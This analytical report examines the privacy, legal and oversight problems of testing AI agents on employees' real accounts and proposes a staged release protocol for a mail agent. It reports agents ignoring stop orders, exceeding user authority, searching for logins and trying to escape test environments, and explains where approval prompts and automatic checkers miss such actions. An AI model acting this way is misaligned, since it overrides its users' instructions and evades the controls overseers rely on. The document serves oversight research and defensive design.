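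Permission to keep a transcript for investigations does not cover training. The AEPD gives retraining a model as an example of an unrelated purpose. Retraining may be lawful, but the company has to justify it separately. Tests built from recorded sessions, such as Anthropic's replay of a week of employees' prompts, don't change the model, but they also reuse the data of anyone mentioned in those sessions.

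A company can delete a log, but Norris and colleagues note that a model trained on sensitive text can be difficult to "untrain" and may later repeat that text word for word. They advise companies to check data before training and to limit access to the resulting model to people who were already allowed to see the data. A company that plans to release the model to the public cannot limit access this way, so it would have to keep the sensitive messages out of the training data.

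Data collected for training can also leak before anyone trains on it. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that Meta halted its recording programme on June 22 after sensitive employee data, reportedly including private conversations and performance data, turned out to be accessible to the entire staff. Business Standard adds that Meta has not said whether it used the recordings for training, and that participation would be optional if the programme returned. Employees could then choose whether to have their screens recorded, but the people they were talking to would have no such choice.

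Getting data back from another company can be harder still. In *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, Illingworth describes how staff of the Dutch city of Eindhoven uploaded personal data to public AI websites in 2025, including CVs and documents about young people in the care of the city's support services. Dutch media later reported that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in one month. The city asked OpenAI to delete them, but as of June 2026 OpenAI had not confirmed doing so. The employees were using chatbots rather than testing an agent, but the residents had no more say than the people in the engineer's mailbox.

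### AI law on use before release

Laws written specifically for AI deal mostly with products on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how these laws treat systems that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go furthest in covering internal use. Both require large developers of the most capable models to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must review these assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and must send regulators confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every quarter.

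California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who raise concerns about such risks, and New York requires developers to register.

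Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results, so it is unclear whether a first trial with 50 employees would count. The internal-use duties concern catastrophes, so a company could meet them fully and still let an agent forward an applicant's CV to a stranger, which is a matter for privacy law.

The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who argue that a research exemption in the EU AI Act covers the tests that led to this year's break-ins. Kwon and Casper read the exemption narrowly, as covering systems built and used solely for scientific research, such as a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it. In their view, an agent that speeds up the development of commercial models does not qualify.

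The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use, so Kwon and Casper think the exclusion ends when an internal system starts doing real work. An engineer's agent that repairs an actual build is under test and in use at the same time. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which makes the lawyers' argument weaker for live accounts than for evaluations that were supposed to stay in a sandbox. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that important boundaries remain untested.

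Even if the Act covers a mail agent, it may not impose much, since its strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment. Companies have separate duties for general-purpose models, which begin when they place a model on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most models that companies use internally for real work. But the recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company can't easily claim this exemption if the agent's mistakes affect the rights of applicants or customers whose emails are in the mailbox.

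Kwon and Casper find that regulators learn little about internal use even where the law covers it. The two American laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither provides for an independent check. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to report. A company might assess a model in January, retrain it every day in February and consider each change too small to report. The differences between snapshots of Mythos Preview suggest that much could go unreported this way.

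The AI Act leaves data-protection law in place, so the GDPR applies however the argument about research is settled. The EDPB said in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it would publish guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the two laws interact.

### The comparison with ordinary software

If it is acceptable for ordinary office software and human assistants to handle strangers' messages, it seems odd to object when an agent reads the same mailbox. Spam filters scan every incoming message, search indexes copy the words, and backups keep them for years. Companies don't ask senders for permission, and email would hardly work if they had to. People who write to a company can also expect a human assistant to open the mail.

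An agent that searches the mailbox, shows the result only to its user and leaves no lasting transcript does little that a search program doesn't, which is a good reason not to require every correspondent's consent. The AEPD's travel example supports the comparison because it depends on whether the use of the data changes, not on whether a person or a program does the work. An agent can even expose less, for example by checking a guest list without showing anybody the other names.

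Companies have long tested unfinished software on other people's data. In Microsoft's trial of LAN Manager, employees could have lost files even if they had not heard of the test.

The comparison becomes weaker as the agent gets more freedom to act. A spam filter can delay or lose an applicant's message, but it can't reply, attach another applicant's CV or pass on a remark about the applicant's health. An agent that can send mail can do all three, and a stranger's message may lead it to. A human assistant could make the same mistakes, but would usually know that an applicant's illness is private. The company also has some idea of the assistant's judgement from an interview and a trial period, whereas it runs a staff test to find out what the agent's judgement is like.

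Under the GDPR, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the agent drafts a rejection letter and a recruiter reads the application before deciding whether to send the letter, the applicant is in much the same position as without the agent. If the agent rejects the applicant and sends the letter itself, the company has let an unfinished product decide whether someone gets a job.

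## How well people catch an agent's dangerous actions

Companies often defend tests on real accounts by saying that the employee is watching and can refuse an action or stop the agent. For example, a recruiter who reads an agent's rejection letter before it goes out can still catch a mistake. Amazon relied partly on this argument when it explained that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

The argument holds only if the employee sees the action, understands what it will do, and can stop it in time.

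An approval prompt should ensure that the employee at least sees the action, because the agent waits for an answer. But many people turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command.

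People who see a prompt may not understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of them. A prompt typically shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves everything in the script.

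An agent that waits for approval gives the user as long as they need to check each action. If it runs freely, the user has to notice a bad action and interrupt it, and a command can delete a folder in less than a second. Even a quick reaction may not help, as Summer Yue found when the agent ignored three orders to stop. People tend to take the riskier option of letting agents run freely more often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users still supervise the agent, interrupting it in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but they now depend on reacting fast enough.

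### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published a controlled study of whether people refuse dangerous actions when a prompt lets them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no damage.

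The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. This fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who have approved a long run of harmless actions stop reading. But Anthropic doesn't say whether each command appeared at a random point in the session. If hasty testers got through more prompts before reaching the command, part of the decline comes from their haste rather than fatigue.

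Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own code was not at risk. Some may have correctly assumed that nothing they approved could do harm. An engineer working in a real repository might read more carefully before approving an action.

People did much better in two independent tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, for example by reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The second test, reported in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, was a browser game in which players made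 409,000 decisions under time pressure about whether to approve a coding agent's commands. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. But they approved one familiar-looking script 64.7% of the time, even though a log just above the prompt showed that it sent data to an outside address.

| Who decided | How common dangerous or unauthorised actions were | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
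| Anthropic's paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Players of the browser game | About 34% of commands | About two-thirds |

How often bad actions appeared probably explains part of the gap. Players who have just seen a threat expect another, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. Office work is more like Anthropic's study in this respect, since most of what an agent does is harmless. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. The tests differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

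If fatigue is the problem, asking less often might help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention runs down, and calculates that a system that asks about more actions can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. It did not test this on people. Yan's study included a group who saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged as doubtful, including all seven unauthorised ones. They approved 46% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 40% for the group who answered all 18 prompts. The participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue. But the result is a warning for any system that passes doubtful actions to its user, because people approved nearly half of the unauthorised actions even though the model had flagged them all.

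### Reviewing the plan

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger either, because users also reject plans when they prefer another approach.

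The contrast suggests that people engage more when they can answer the question. Users can judge a plan because it describes the work in ordinary language and they know what they wanted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar pattern. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A company could therefore ask users to review the plan, and ask them again before the agent departs from it or changes something important. In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

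Reviewing an agent's plan also has weaknesses. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, participants judged plans poorly on high-risk tasks, where every initial plan had flaws. Involving them in the planning generally made the plans worse, though it helped with one that contained an error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that even experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. An engineer who approves a plan to remove unused files hasn't seen which files the agent will choose, so someone or something still has to compare each action with what the user wanted.

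### How an automatic check decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to check the agent's actions. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent could read and search files without a check. It could also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because the user could review those edits later in the change history. Almost everything else went to the checking model, which received the user's messages and the agent's commands. It did not receive the agent's explanations, which might have persuaded it to approve a dangerous action, or the pages and files the agent had read, which might have contained an attacker's instructions.

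The checker first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, but the full process blocked only 0.4%. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

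Anthropic also tried the checker on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated weak evidence as the user's consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the branch's history.

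The check does much worse when a request doesn't state its limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a system that also held other people's. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Some were edits to project files, which never reached the checker, but it also passed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

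Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that checkers miss unauthorised actions largely because they are not given the rules those actions break. The researchers ran the same tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, whose checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the unauthorised actions. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. One such rule was that the user could delete only their own files. Stronger checking models did not reliably help.

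The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The share of unauthorised actions they approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none of them attempted anything unauthorised in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, which an employee's own instructions may not be. But the employee usually knows which jobs and files belong to whom, and can write this down before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers already begin their oversight at this stage, while configuring the agent and planning the task.

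### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that scored at least 7 on Anthropic's ten-point scale.

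These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with auto mode. Then 63 sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode would be harmful, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

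People also choose a mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand when working on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the work where mistakes are serious. So the comparison can't establish that auto mode prevented harm, but it shows that serious harm gets past manual approval in real work.

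### Whether expert staff would do better

Employees of an AI company know that the agent is new, understand its commands better than most people, and have seen agents fail, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to count on this making them more careful. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

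Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing of incidents does not necessarily make people careless, since careless users may run into more of them. The habits were also self-reported. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve access to passwords or destructive commands without close review.

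Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners examined an agent's actions depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. A new agent should start with less trust, but Anthropic's staff checked Mythos Preview less than earlier models because it was more capable. Mitchell and colleagues connect this kind of problem to an irony of automation that the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practised and aware its operator is when it needs help.

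None of these studies tested an AI company's employees with an unreleased agent on their own accounts. Employees refused some of the 52 overeager agent actions in Anthropic's data, so staff do catch some, but nobody can calculate how often without knowing how many they approved. Reviewing transcripts afterwards can uncover actions that everybody missed, but it comes too late for those that can't be undone.

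Few Anthropic employees now approve each action an agent takes. Willison asked the company's Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar how they run Claude Code safely, and they replied that "almost every single person uses auto mode". Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constant prompts, but points out that its check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Some of its customers also manually review messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding work but reads every code review the agent writes before a colleague receives it.

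## Release stages that limit what an early agent can do

People miss many of an agent's dangerous actions and automatic checks miss some, so a company testing an early agent also has to limit what an unnoticed action can do. Software engineers face a similar problem whenever they release a new version of a program. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's handbooks on keeping services reliable, reports that most incidents at Google begin with a change to a program or its settings. Tests catch only some faults beforehand, so engineers give a new version a small amount of real work, watch what happens, and give it more if nothing goes wrong.

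### How engineers release ordinary software

In a canary release, a small share of traffic goes to the new version, and engineers compare it with the old one. Google gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it gets 5% of traffic instead of all of it, the overall failure rate is 1% instead of 20%. A rise that small can be hard to see among other errors, so engineers have to count failures separately for each version. They also run both versions at the same time, because comparing Monday's version with Sunday's would partly measure the difference between a working day and a weekend. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation service Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

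In a shadow run, which Google calls traffic teeing, the company sends copies of real requests to the new version, while users receive only the old version's answers. Engineers can compare the two sets of answers without exposing users to the new version's mistakes. But the new version can still disrupt the old one if both use the same stored data.

Release rings are successively larger groups of users who receive a new release in turn. Microsoft's *Safe deployment practices* describes a team that uses five rings, starting with internal users who tolerate bugs, moving on to customers who use many parts of the product, and ending with everyone else. The release usually stays in each ring for 24 hours, including a full working day, before it moves to the next. For its online services, Microsoft makes the service's own developers the first ring and all its employees the second. Microsoft's *Explore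 CI-CD with deployment rings* explains that automatic health checks can halt a release between rings.

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes flags that typically open a feature to between 1% and 10% of users before everyone gets it. Engineers can switch off one faulty feature and leave the others on. A rollback replaces the whole new version with the old one. Google's installation tools roll back automatically if a newly started server crashes or malfunctions.

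An error budget is the number of failures a team will accept over a period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service with a target of answering 99.9% of requests correctly. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 failures. Once it exceeds that, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

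### Where the assumptions fail for agents

These methods make ordinary software safer, assuming that a version with few users can do little harm, that restoring the old version also restores the old state, and that faults show up quickly in measurements.

Google's calculation works because a failed request mostly harms the person who made it, so the harm grows with the share of users. It doesn't cover incidents such as a data leak, according to a footnote. With an agent, one user can harm everybody, as when an early version of Mythos Preview stopped evaluations across Anthropic at a single researcher's request. Five volunteers may be a tiny share of a company's staff, but if each has a mailbox like the one imagined earlier, with 1,760 correspondents, the test could affect up to 8,800 people.

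Shared systems can also spoil the comparison between versions. If the new agent misfiles a document in a team folder, the old agent may work from the wrong document, making both versions look equally bad.

Rollback replaces the program but doesn't reverse what the program did. Brooker (2022), in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, a personal essay by an Amazon engineer, points out that rolling back doesn't repair data that a faulty version has corrupted, lost or leaked. Rolling back can cause trouble even when the change itself was harmless. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses the files it saves, which the old version can't read after a rollback. Amazon's engineers therefore introduce such a change in two steps. They update every server to read the new format, then wait a few days before letting the servers write it.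 They also practise the rollback before the release. A paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database, quoted by Willison (2022), warns that the state after a rollback may still differ from the original one.

An agent makes irreversible changes during ordinary work. Restoring the previous snapshot won't recall an email, make a colleague forget a salary they have seen, or recover a meeting room that someone else has since booked.

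An agent's faults are also harder to count. A failing web server usually returns an error code, but an agent that invites the wrong Anna to a meeting gets the same success code as if it had invited the right one. Staged releases assume that most faults appear soon enough for engineers to catch them by waiting, an assumption Brooker considers less obvious than it seems. Waiting helps only if the system is doing work, so engineers may have learned very little by Monday about a snapshot that staff received on Friday evening. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one piece of work takes. An agent might need three weeks to arrange a round of job interviews, so Microsoft's usual 24 hours would be far too short.

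A company therefore has to expand both an agent's access and its number of users in stages. A test with five employees whose agents can send mail and delete files may cause more harm than a test with 500 employees whose agents can only write drafts.

### A protocol for a mail and calendar agent

Suppose a company wants its staff to test an agent that sorts mail, drafts replies and arranges meetings. The following protocol combines elements of release engineering, mail services' permission systems and AI companies' practice, but no published trial has tested the combination.

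| Stage | Who takes part | What permits the next stage | What forces a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of recorded tasks | Reviewers, using sessions from staff who agreed | No seriously harmful proposals, and no more errors than the current snapshot | A seriously harmful proposal, which sends the snapshot back to its developers |
| 2. Invented account | A test team that plays the correspondents | The agent keeps to its instructions in long sessions, and the stop control and backup work | An attempt to contact anyone outside the test |
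| 3. Read-only access | A few volunteers from the agent's own team | Volunteers would accept nearly all the proposed actions | An attempt to use a login found in the mail |
| 4. Drafts only | The same volunteers | Few drafts contain a wrong recipient, fact or promise | Confidential material in a draft to the wrong person |
| 5. Reversible actions with a delay | Volunteers from several departments | Volunteers undo few changes, and a sample of changes restores fully | A change that nobody can restore |
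| 6. Narrow irreversible actions | Volunteers, and colleagues who agreed to receive the messages | Recipients find no serious errors | An attempt to send outside the permitted list or purpose |
| 7. Wider staff use | One department at a time | The next department joins if the errors stay within budget | A spent error budget, or any serious irreversible harm |

After returning an agent to an earlier stage, the team adds the failure to the recorded tasks or the invented account, so that the next snapshot is tested on it before getting access to a real mailbox. The team also writes down what each stage left untested. Singh and colleagues include this residual risk in their definition of a sandbox.

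### A gateway between the agent and the mailbox

The permissions that mail services offer don't match these stages. Neither Outlook nor Gmail has a permission for drafts alone. Microsoft has separate permissions for reading Outlook mail, changing it and sending it. The permission to change mail lets a program create drafts but not send them, which fits stage 4, but it also lets the program delete messages. Google says that Gmail's permission for managing drafts also covers sending. The ordinary permission to read Outlook mail opens the volunteer's whole mailbox, even if the test needs only three months of messages about software builds.

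The company can solve this by putting a small program, or gateway, between the agent and the mail service. The gateway holds the credential and passes on only the requests that the current stage allows, with a feature flag for each kind of request. The agent never sees the credential and so can't use it elsewhere. Anthropic similarly advises outside evaluators to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment. The agent should also run on a separate machine with no signed-in browser and no connections except to the gateway and the model. Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

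The gateway should use an identity created for the agent. Microsoft offers such identities through Entra Agent ID. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that schedules meetings for Alice can manage only Alice's calendar. The system blocks agents from getting the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator. But it allows roles such as Exchange Administrator and Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator, so the company has to withhold those itself.

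Separate identities have limits. Entra creates them from a shared template that holds the login credentials, and Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that anyone who steals those credentials may be able to affect every agent made from the template. A company could limit the damage by using a different template for each stage. Microsoft also says that its record of requests to mail and other services doesn't yet separate agents from ordinary applications and users, so investigators have to match it with the sign-in logs. The gateway can keep its own, clearer log.

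In the early stages, the agent's credential should expire quickly. *Microsoft OAuth scopes for email and calendar*, documentation from Nylas, a company that connects software to mail services, says that Microsoft's access tokens last 60 minutes unless the program can renew them. Renewal needs an extra permission, but Microsoft's own login library requests it by default, so a team could accidentally give its agent lasting access.

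### Replay and an invented account

Replay comes first because it needs no live credentials. The agent receives an old request, and whenever it uses a tool, a program returns the recorded result instead of contacting the mail server. Reviewers compare its proposed actions with those of the snapshot that staff already use. Anthropic similarly replayed a week of employees' prompts, but this missed the harder jobs that staff gave a better model. Replay also fails when the new agent takes an action the old one didn't, such as searching the mailbox for "forecast" instead of "budget", because there is no recorded result to return. It is therefore most useful for testing the agent's next step at important moments, such as just before an earlier agent deleted something.

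The invented account lets the agent complete a task. It is on the real mail service and contains as many messages as an old working mailbox, because Summer Yue's toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Google warns that artificial traffic exercises a program's code well but doesn't reproduce the range of states that real use creates. The test team therefore has to add disorder, such as duplicate contacts with conflicting details, a calendar server that times out, and messages with planted instructions.

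The agent has full permission to read, delete and send mail in this account. It won't have all of those permissions in a real mailbox until several stages later. The gateway delivers the agent's mail only to other test accounts, because an invented address could belong to a stranger. Google mentions a similar danger in sending artificial traffic to a billing system, which might start charging real customers.

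The team measures whether the agent still follows its standing instructions after compaction, whether it keeps answering messages that need no reply, and what it does when a tool fails. It also presses the stop control during a long run of commands and restores the account from a backup, to confirm that both work before the agent gets access to a volunteer's mailbox.

### Reading and drafting in a real mailbox

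The first real mailboxes belong to volunteers on the team that builds the agent, the equivalent of Microsoft's first ring. The gateway holds a read-only credential that lasts an hour, and it passes on only the folders the volunteer has chosen. The agent does a shadow run on new mail while the volunteer works as usual. The volunteer later marks each proposal as right, harmless or harmful, and a second person checks a sample.

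Read-only access is still risky because a mailbox contains password-reset links and text from strangers. In this stage the agent has no web access, and the gateway withholds reset links and login codes. Reviewers check whether the agent tries to use credentials it found elsewhere in the mail. Mythos Preview sometimes searched for logins when it lacked one, so withholding access also tests whether an agent will do the same.

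In the drafts stage, the agent writes replies, but only the volunteer can send them. On the calendar, the agent can propose events but not add guests, because adding guests can send them an invitation. Nylas' *Google OAuth scopes* lists one permission for reading a Google calendar and another for creating or updating events, so the gateway again has to allow private events and block invitations.

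The team measures how often volunteers correct a recipient, a fact or a promise. It shouldn't assume that every draft sent unchanged was correct, because people approve many things without reading them. A second reader can check a sample. The gateway can also show an occasional draft with a deliberate error, and block it if the volunteer presses send. Anthropic measured its paid testers' attention in a similar way. Volunteers should know beforehand that some drafts will be tests.

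### Acting and sending

In stage 5, the agent may archive and label messages, move them to the trash, and reserve time in the volunteer's own calendar. The gateway waits ten minutes before each change so the volunteer can cancel it. Larger changes need a longer wait and could be modeled on Amazon's two-step releases. For example, the agent might label 400 newsletters as ready for the trash, leave them in the inbox for three days, and then move only those that still have the label. Google offers a Gmail permission that prevents a program from bypassing the trash to delete messages permanently. This permission also allows the program to send email, which the gateway has to block.

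The team measures how many changes volunteers undo, and restores a random sample to check that everything comes back. Even a perfect restoration may not undo the harm, for example if the agent archives a tax notice and the volunteer misses the deadline. The gateway should therefore keep any urgent or official mail it can detect out of this stage.

At first, the agent can send only one kind of message, such as a confirmation of meeting times to 20 colleagues who have agreed to the test. It supplies a date, a time and a room, and the gateway puts these into a fixed message labeled as coming from a test agent. The agent can't leak a contract this way because the message has no place for other text. As Microsoft describes it, the permission to send Outlook mail has no limit on recipients, so the gateway also has to enforce the list of colleagues and a daily maximum. With that maximum in place,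 keeping the number of users small limits the harm, since ten volunteers with five messages each can produce at most 50 wrong confirmations a day. The team also asks some recipients whether the details were right, since others may not notice or report an error.

The company expands access one department at a time, because recruiters' mailboxes contain different people and problems from engineers'. New participants get only the actions that have passed the earlier stages. If the company later wants the agent to answer customers or attach files, each new ability starts again at the draft stage.

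An error budget becomes useful at this point. Suppose 50 employees' agents each make 200 reversible changes a day for 20 working days, or 200,000 changes. If the company accepts one mistake per 1,000 changes, the budget is 200 mistakes, and the agents go back to writing drafts once they use it up. Thurgood also requires a written investigation when one incident uses more than 20% of the budget (here, more than 40 mistakes). The budget should cover only reversible mistakes, because correctly archiving thousands of newsletters doesn't make up for leaking one medical report.

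### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Yue's agent carried on after three messages telling it to stop, so the stop control has to work even when the agent ignores instructions. Google builds kill switches into products and can turn off parts of a phone app from its own servers. In this protocol, the volunteer has a button on both phone and laptop that makes the gateway refuse all further requests. Cancelling the agent's permission may not be enough, because a session that is already open can continue afterward.

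If the agent exceeds a limit, the gateway can also stop it automatically. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a similar automatic stop for its evaluations. When a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Google's launch checklist includes setting up backups for any new service that stores lasting data. A test agent must also have no access to the backups, or one mistake could destroy both the original data and the backup. Microsoft has a separate permission for backing up and restoring a mailbox, which requires an administrator's consent. The company testing the agent can give this permission to a backup program on another machine and withhold it from the agent.

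The company also depends on volunteers to report what went wrong, including their own mistakes. Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide in advance which events need a written report, and to describe the causes without blaming anyone. Google's usual triggers include any data loss or monitoring failure. People who fear punishment tend to keep problems to themselves, and a volunteer who sent a disastrous draft without reading it has an obvious reason to stay quiet. Google also omits information that could identify a user from these reports. A report on a mail agent should likewise leave out the name of the applicant whose CV went to the wrong person.

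### Starting again with each snapshot

Each new snapshot starts again at stage 1, even if the last one behaved well. Replay and much of the work with the invented account can run unattended overnight. The new snapshot can then do its shadow run in the volunteers' mailboxes while the old one keeps its current access. Both read the same mail, but only the old one acts, so volunteers still have a working agent and the team can compare the two. A new tool or a memory that lasts between sessions should also send the agent back to an earlier stage, since either can change what it does even if the model is the same.

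The company should avoid replacing the agent and the model that checks it on the same day. If both are based on the same new model, they could make the same mistake, and the checker would then add little protection. In Brooker's example of backup machines, a machine that is out of order for one month a year is available about 92% of the time. Two such machines, either of which can do the job, are available 99.3% of the time if they fail independently, but only 92% if they always fail together.

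### What companies do now

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that already works under several of these limits. It investigates failures in the systems that build and test the company's code, and an administrator has given it its own service account. It mostly makes repairs by proposing code changes, which an engineer reviews and merges. In one incident, it found that a feature flag had made about 44 tests disappear, and a colleague switched the flag back. Anthropic also publishes a setup kit for other companies. The kit first lets them watch an agent work through a fictional team's incidents, then gives them an agent with read-only access that diagnoses problems in their own systems.

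The same engineer has another agent with the engineer's own permissions. It runs canary releases of new software and raises or lowers the feature flags automatically. An untested snapshot wouldn't get that much access under the protocol, but the article doesn't say which snapshots either agent uses, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic would give an untested one that much access.

In August Anthropic said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It runs its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or under auto mode's checks. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

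Anthropic has applied a rule much like re-entry to its model training environments. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before being used again. The published procedure for Mythos Preview was the 24-hour review, followed by access for staff. The August announcement doesn't describe stages in which a new snapshot can at first only read, then draft, and later send.

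The training environments also show how a rule for returning to an earlier stage can fail. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. A team eager to reach the next stage will be tempted to dismiss warnings too, which is a good reason to let somebody outside the team decide whether to go back.

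### What the stages cost

If each stage lasted two weeks, a snapshot would take 12 weeks to reach wider staff use. Staff used several versions of Mythos Preview in half that time, so most snapshots would be obsolete before they were allowed to send a message. It would also take longer to discover faults that appear only in wide use.

A shorter release process for small changes would help. Google gave low-risk launches a much shorter checklist, and by 2008 they made up 30% of its reviews. Even so, by 2009 Google was notorious for how hard it was to launch a small service there. Developers may also misjudge which changes to an agent are small, so replay results are a better basis for shortening the later stages than the amount of retraining.

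Somebody also has to maintain the safeguards by adapting the gateway when the mail service changes, keeping the invented mailbox plausible and reading the samples. The gateway is a tempting target for attackers because it holds credentials for every volunteer's mailbox. Anthropic set up its on-call agent in hours, but that agent used existing connections to the company's tools.

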